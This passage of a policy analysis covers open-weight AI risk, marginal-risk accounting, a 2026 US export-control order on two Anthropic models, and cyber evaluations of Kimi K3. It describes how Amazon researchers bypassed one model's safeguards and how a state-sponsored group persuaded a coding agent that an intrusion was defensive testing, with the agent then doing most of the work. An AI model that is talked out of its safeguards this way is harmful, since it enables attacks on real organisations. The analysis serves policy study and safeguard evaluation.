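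### What NTIA compared

NTIA found in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could find on the internet. Making a pathogen also takes laboratory equipment and expertise. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear, because hackers already had free tools and might not switch. NTIA thought help with phishing might be the largest near-term effect. Offenders were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

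With open weights, security firms could adapt a model to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to its developer. Academics could study how the model works, and small businesses could build products without depending on a large company that might cut off their access. NTIA was cautious about the economic gains because a start-up with free weights still needs computing power and skilled staff, and a few companies control most of both.

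NTIA did not quantify these effects. It concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks exceeded the marginal benefits.

### Why it chose monitoring

Because both sides of the decision rule were unknown, NTIA compared the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late. A restriction would make models harder to inspect and could push investment and talent to other countries. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights, much as courts had protected source code. A ban would also cut off the evidence officials needed to judge whether it was justified. But if the government left developers alone or subsidised openness, it would be unprepared for a dangerous model. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

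NTIA therefore proposed that agencies collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Much of the evidence would come from closed models, because open models tend to gain the same abilities months or years later. This interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", could give officials time to decide what to do about a dangerous ability found in a closed model before an open model had it. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task.

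NTIA gave the example of a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. Officials would ask how much training the builder would need and how hard the materials would be to get.

| Who could build the weapon with a model's help | Where they could get the materials | Options for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a specialised doctorate | Heavily regulated supplier | Do nothing |
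| Someone with a specialised master's degree | Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict certain models, or restrict the materials |
| An average person | Heavily regulated supplier | Restrict certain models |

In the master's-degree case, controlling materials might be enough, and the models could stay open. In the average-person case, the government has already controlled the materials, so only the models are left to restrict. This follows the decision rule, which considers mitigation before restriction. NTIA also favoured openness, and would consider intervening only once marginal risks "substantially" outweighed marginal benefits.

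The size threshold in Biden's order was already out of date. NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, too small to count as dual-use under the order, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

### What became of the plan

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, six months after NTIA's report. His administration first removed requirements for safety reviews, then in June 2026 set up "nominally voluntary" reviews of new models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*.

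The US government has wavered on open weights. In July 2026 the White House was leaning towards bans on particular Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. On 4 August officials told American companies that the new testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. Later that month the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies for national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

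Government tests of closed models still serve part of NTIA's plan by giving early warning of what open models will be able to do. But NTIA also wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights, and to publish the results where possible. Under the exemption, the programme will not show whether an open model has caught up with a closed model that worried the testers.

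### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

NTIA's report quotes *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024), a paper by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere. It sets out six steps for judging how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse, and applies them to two cases, including fake sexual imagery of real people.

| Step | Question | Fake sexual imagery |
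|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | People have long used Photoshop for it, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women with older AI methods |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms can remove images, and a charity coordinates takedowns, but the software runs on home computers and has spread widely |
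| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, users can remove the safeguards, and victims have already suffered |
| Ease of defence | Can defences adapt? | Governments cannot stop the general models spreading, but can act against versions tailored for this purpose and against distribution |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Abusers may move to encrypted or anonymous platforms, and better safeguards on new models will not affect old ones |

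Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here and that defence would be hard, so in the decision rule H is large and m is low. But many image models run on a phone or laptop, and people already have copies, so e is close to zero for a restriction on the general models. It may be much higher for action against websites that host the tailored versions. A large marginal risk therefore does not by itself justify restricting the weights. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot settle a release decision because it cannot weigh risks against benefits. It also covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

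The other case, automated searches for software flaws, had a different result. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, since attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence they knew of that criminals had succeeded with open models. Under the sixth step, they listed their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. AI models have since found thousands of flaws in widely used software, so an analyst would have to check both assumptions again.

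Kapoor and colleagues also graded one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of the seven incomplete. A study of phishing did not address whether emails written with an open model would get past existing filters. One on disinformation showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably larger. A biosecurity study did not compare its results with what people could find online. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. The omissions do not make the other studies wrong, but they help explain why researchers disagreed so sharply, since each had examined a different part of the problem.

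### The moving baseline

NTIA's third condition compares a model with open models already public, so it doesn't limit the total harm from a series of releases. Suppose a government allows any open release that adds no more than $40 million a year to the harm people can already do with public models. Ten developers release models in turn, each a little more capable than the last and each adding $30 million. All ten pass, and together they cause $300 million of harm a year. If officials had measured each model against a world without any of the ten, the second would have failed, at $60 million.

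The problem is worse for open models because their developers cannot withdraw them. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it, and the baseline falls again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging each open release against the previous one, calling the practice a "slippery slope". An online forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can split one large step into several small ones, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

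The decision rule avoids part of this problem because it has no fixed allowance for harm. If each of the ten models adds $35 million of benefit and $30 million of harm, together they add $350 million of benefit and $300 million of harm, and allowing them all is right. The mistake comes from measuring harm and benefit against different baselines. Suppose each new model is worth only $10 million more than the one before, while open models as a whole are worth $100 million. An advocate who compares the $30 million of added harm with the $100 million will approve every release, even though each one adds only $10 million of benefit.

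Even consistent accounting of marginal risk can understate the harm when developers act at the same time. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, each can argue that its own adds no risk because the other's will be available anyway. By this reasoning, each release has a marginal risk of zero, although the two together cause all the added harm.

### How companies and the EU code use comparisons

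AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards they would then apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these frameworks for GovAI, a research institute. As of October 2025, 13 organisations had published one, and at least six of them referred to competitors' models in some way.

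Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and after consulting governments. From October 2024 the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because the added risk from Anthropic would then be "small". Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause with more conditions in April 2025. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said it might protect a model's weights less strictly if similar models with weaker security were already public.

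Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements well. A company would have to measure a rival's model and safeguards from outside, when it often struggles to measure its own. The total risk would stay the same only if criminals already knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. Even then, harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, would rise as more people used poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues also point out that some courts would reject the companies' reasoning. If a worker develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it, a court may hold every mine liable, although no single mine could have prevented the illness.

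European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best available, so the baseline can only become safer. The AI companies' clauses allow the least careful developer to lower the baseline for everyone.

Companies rewrite their frameworks, so these clauses may have changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) found changes that developers had not disclosed. One company announced a new schedule for its risk reports without saying it had dropped an earlier promise to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

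The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, seems to accept the comparison for security measures, which protect weights from theft. That makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a closed model if an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped draft the code, found it unclear whether the code also accepts the comparison for safety measures such as refusals and filters.

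Developers also use the moving baseline when they release open models. Brooks noted in AI Frontiers that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would make this a general rule, with the strictest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and only light checks for those well behind. But because the best closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed the strictest tests one year could qualify for light checks the next with the same abilities. According to the framework, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline.

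### A fixed baseline or a cap on total risk

One remedy is to measure every model against a world without modern AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate how often attacks would happen and succeed without language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they use this kind of baseline or one that includes the models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other baselines in use, including human performance and a company's own previous model.

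A fixed baseline, the world before AI, becomes harder to estimate every year. By 2030 nobody will know how many frauds criminals would have committed without AI, because criminals, banks and software will all have changed in response to it. Using this baseline also attributes to a new model some harm that restricting the model would not prevent. In the example of the ten releases, refusing the second model would save $30 million a year, not $60 million, because the first is already out. A regulator needs to compare a new model with existing models to see what refusing it would achieve, and with a world before AI to see whether the whole policy has gone wrong.

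If the government in the example capped total risk at $150 million a year, it would allow five of the ten releases and refuse the rest unless someone first reduced the harm from the earlier ones. The forum post instead suggests limiting how fast risk may rise, though its writer had never seen anyone propose this. Either limit requires a regulator to estimate total risk. Williams and colleagues consider this harder than estimating a difference, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Foreign releases could also use up the cap. If Chinese companies accounted for the whole $150 million, the American government would have to refuse every American model to stay at its cap, and the next Chinese release would exceed it anyway.

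### Who has to prove what

Brooks thinks those who want a restriction should have to supply the evidence. His 2025 article argued that a risk estimate consists of the probability of harm, its size, and how confident anyone can be in both. He cited an international review of AI safety published that year, which found that experts were widely divided on the chance of losing control of AI, that there was no scientific consensus on whether AI could manipulate public opinion, and that it was unclear whether AI helped attackers more than defenders. Brooks also argued that the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". That claim now looks much weaker for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software flaws.

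*Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite view, that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and that a model's dangers may become known only after people have downloaded it. NTIA had made the same point about its own plan, saying that unless research and monitoring improved, the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models.

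The value of waiting depends heavily on the odds of harm. Suppose a planned open model is worth $50 million a year to its users and has a one-in-ten chance of adding $1 billion of harm a year, but otherwise adds none. Six months of testing would show which case is true. Waiting would cost $25 million once, while releasing the model immediately would bring an expected $100 million of harm every year, with no way to recall it. At odds of one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million a year, and even ten years of it would cost less than the wait. Brooks complains that nobody can say which odds are right.

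Developers can also collect evidence by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI feared that propagandists would use its GPT-2 language model, so it published the model's four sizes one at a time between February and November 2019, and found no evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay had few drawbacks, but a staged release will not reveal harms that take longer to develop.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Brooks would accept a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to commission independent tests before release, share the results with government institutes, and document their reasons for releasing. Both sides would therefore often have the same test results. If those results were inconclusive, Brooks would release the model, while *Beyond the Binary* would withhold it.

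Because of the White House's August 2026 exemption, the American programme will not supply those results for open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished writing it.

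## The June 2026 US order on two closed models

NTIA had wanted officials to restrict a model only if it crossed a threshold set in advance. The US government published no threshold and no test results when it first used export controls to cut off access to a running AI model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made several promises.

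### What Mythos Preview could do

The US issued the order out of fear of hacking, a concern Anthropic had raised in April when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

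Mythos Preview also turned flaws into working attacks, which earlier models rarely managed. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts when given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to write an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

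Anthropic was testing its own product, but outside testers also found that the model's cyber capabilities had improved. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from its predecessors. A newer version then completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, which no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

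Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview, rather than putting it on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible first. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, but think attackers might gain in the short term if developers release them carelessly.

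In the decision rule, this temporary restriction is meant to raise m, the share of harm that mitigation stops, before rivals lower e, the share that the restriction prevents. The head start helps only to the extent that maintainers fix flaws during it. In April they had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and by November they had fixed about one in eight of those Anthropic had reported.

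### The order and how it ended

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders that by then included about 200 firms, according to Fortune (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to Anthropic had told Reuters the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

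Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides give different accounts of the next few hours. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness.

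In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details.

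Lutnick relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

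It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but not the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely defence that a foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the regulations let an American company give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the controlled source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

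On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

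### What the bypass added

Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings with other models to see what Amazon's method added. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The government left these models on sale, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to control others with comparable hacking abilities.

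On this evidence, H was close to zero for the bypass, and so was e, because anyone who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with GPT-5.5. But the evidence comes from a company defending its product, and it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic described the similar flaws it saw on the day of the order as simple. The bypass might also let Fable 5 find harder flaws elsewhere that GPT-5.5 would miss, although Anthropic says it allowed only routine defensive work. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, noted in July that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had checked them.

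The risk from a complete bypass would have been much larger, because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. How much larger depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos 5 was. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the controls. Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* summarises their view that such models are "quite good but not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons.

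British test results partly support both sides. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But in the institute's May tests, the newer Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5.

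On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick about marginal risk. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers rated the safeguards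 more highly than the order implied.

### How well the safeguards worked

A closed model's developer also runs the model, so it can do much of the mitigation itself. An analyst can therefore take H as the harm that Fable 5 would add without safeguards, and count the safeguards in m. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for hacking. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that staff could spot and stop misuse.

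When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 to answer. Porteous and Kaplan compare this with the deliberate errors in the GPS signal, since it lowers performance while leaving the ability intact. Routing also limits marginal risk, because an attacker whose request is blocked receives only what a weaker public model would have told him anyway.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After the order, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases.

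A 99% block rate is weaker than it sounds against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring matters because 99 blocked requests from one account are easy to notice. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

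Monitoring can detect misuse too late to prevent it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group convinced the model that the task was defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Fable 5, but the case gives some basis for Lutnick's fear of foreign intelligence services.

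Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless, and many users complained. The new classifier blocks more of them during ordinary coding and debugging. Suppose users send ten million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that caught 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stopped 2% of the rest would block 990 requests from attackers and about 200,000 from legitimate users. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so users still get an answer, but that may not be enough for a security engineer who needs the stronger model.

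### What the shutdown cost

The order cut off all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 users, far more people than it named. Businesses that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and usually had no contractual remedy. Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

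Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access to Mythos had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Defenders abroad also waited longer to regain access, because only American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's other partners, in the US and abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country without access faces attackers with advanced AI while its own defenders have to manage without it.

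The longer-term harm is distrust. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo, its own satellite system. Customers who want to avoid another shutdown may turn to Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good, which is Rasser's main worry.

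Whether to suspend a model during an investigation depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and how much harm it could do. Suppose Fable 5 is worth $5 million a day to its users, and officials see a one-in-ten chance that the bypass unlocks abilities that would do $10 million of harm a day. Leaving the model on while they check costs an expected $1 million a day, and switching it off costs $5 million. At that level of harm, suspension makes sense only if the chance is above one in two. If the possible harm is $100 million a day, the threshold falls to one in twenty.

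Officials could have withdrawn Fable 5 on any later day, so waiting risked only the harm done in the meantime. This is a reason for a quick check before a shutdown, unless the harm might happen all at once.

### Vetting users instead

Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with whether a person is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. Anthropic's own division between Fable and Mythos is based on users' occupations and who can vouch for them.

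The company has since extended that division. In October it began letting security professionals apply through its Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced on 9 November that Fable 5.2 was available to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

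Porteous and Kaplan recommend a similar approach for AI in general, in which providers check who their customers are, refuse service to known bad actors, and monitor use. Checks outside the conversation would have been useful in 2025, when the Chinese group only had to convince the model that its members were security testers. A check on a customer's employer is much harder to fool, though a spy could still steal a vetted customer's account.

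In the decision rule, vetting keeps L down because the people who benefit most from hacking tools can still get them. Those who cannot pass the check lose out. Glasswing began with some of the largest technology companies, and a freelance researcher or the staff of a small foreign utility may find it harder to qualify. Anthropic lets maintainers of open-source software apply separately, but it does not have the final decision on who gets access. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic wanted to expand Glasswing and the administration stopped it.

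When a model refuses to help defenders, they sometimes turn to other tools, as Hugging Face's staff did when closed models blocked their investigation of a break-in. Vetting defenders for access would help in such a case only if they had qualified before the emergency.

### When may the government block a model?

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review. Developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and officials help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The review is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "This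 isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Officials also had 60 days to write classified tests that would decide which models the review covers. In August the administration declined to publish its framework, according to Leicht. Developers therefore cannot tell in advance how dangerous a model must be for officials to review it, or whether officials compare it with its rivals.

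Rasser proposes an agency created by Congress, with remedies that grow with the danger.

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access, conditions on release, more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, vetted access, required fixes |
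| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The June case belongs in the first row on Anthropic's account, and in the third or fourth on Sacks's. The agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and 30 days to justify its decision in writing, and the government would carry the burden of proof. This procedure follows the decision rule closely because it puts mitigation first and fits the restriction to the remaining harm, but it would need more capacity than the government has. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

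Amodei had proposed his own standard days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" based on outside testing, with protection against political favouritism. He also called for mandatory tests of four dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

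A bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, set a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, the one that would override some state laws.

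The court hearing would have changed the June case most. The Commerce Department would have had to show a judge evidence that it has never made public, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of rival models. But the reported standard does not mention rival models, so a judge might consider only the danger of the model in question. The government could then win against one company while equally capable models from other companies stayed on sale.

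The word "imminent" allows for mitigation, since a danger is less imminent if the developer can patch the weakness first. The standard leaves out the benefit of access. This matters little when the harm is catastrophic but more for lesser harms, which the government could not act on at all. In the hypothetical case of the scanning program, the easy licence passed the decision rule by preventing $30 million a year in ordinary crime, a harm no court would call catastrophic.

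The standard also fails for large risks that build slowly. Suppose a model creates a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid that no other model would make possible. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If users could switch to a slightly weaker model and lose only $80 million a year, the decision rule favours blocking the first model, but a judge would probably not call a 2% yearly chance imminent.

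## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over cyber-capable open weights

Anthropic obeyed the June order by switching two models off everywhere. No developer can do that with a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Five weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. One independent index ranked it third in the world and another second. US officials had to decide how to respond to a powerful model that a foreign company was about to give away, and hacking was the danger they could measure best.

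### How far open models trail at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the earlier closed model that an open model can match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

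The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

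GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI said its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, before the weights were due to be released. One of their tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The table combines CAISI's (2026) findings with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,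 study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength, so the last column overstates what a criminal could get from those models in ordinary use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal may get more from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, so Kimi K3's marginal risk could be larger than its ranking suggests.

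The result also depends on which closed models Kimi K3 is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 38% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. Kimi K3's 32% is not far below Opus 4.8's score. Scores from the two reports are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one.

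The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run. The Last Ones test has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers planted. The model's single success in ten attempts shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network once it has a foothold there. An attacker could keep trying until it worked, but on a real network each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice.

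### Results since July

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the weights would stay private for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. In September CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

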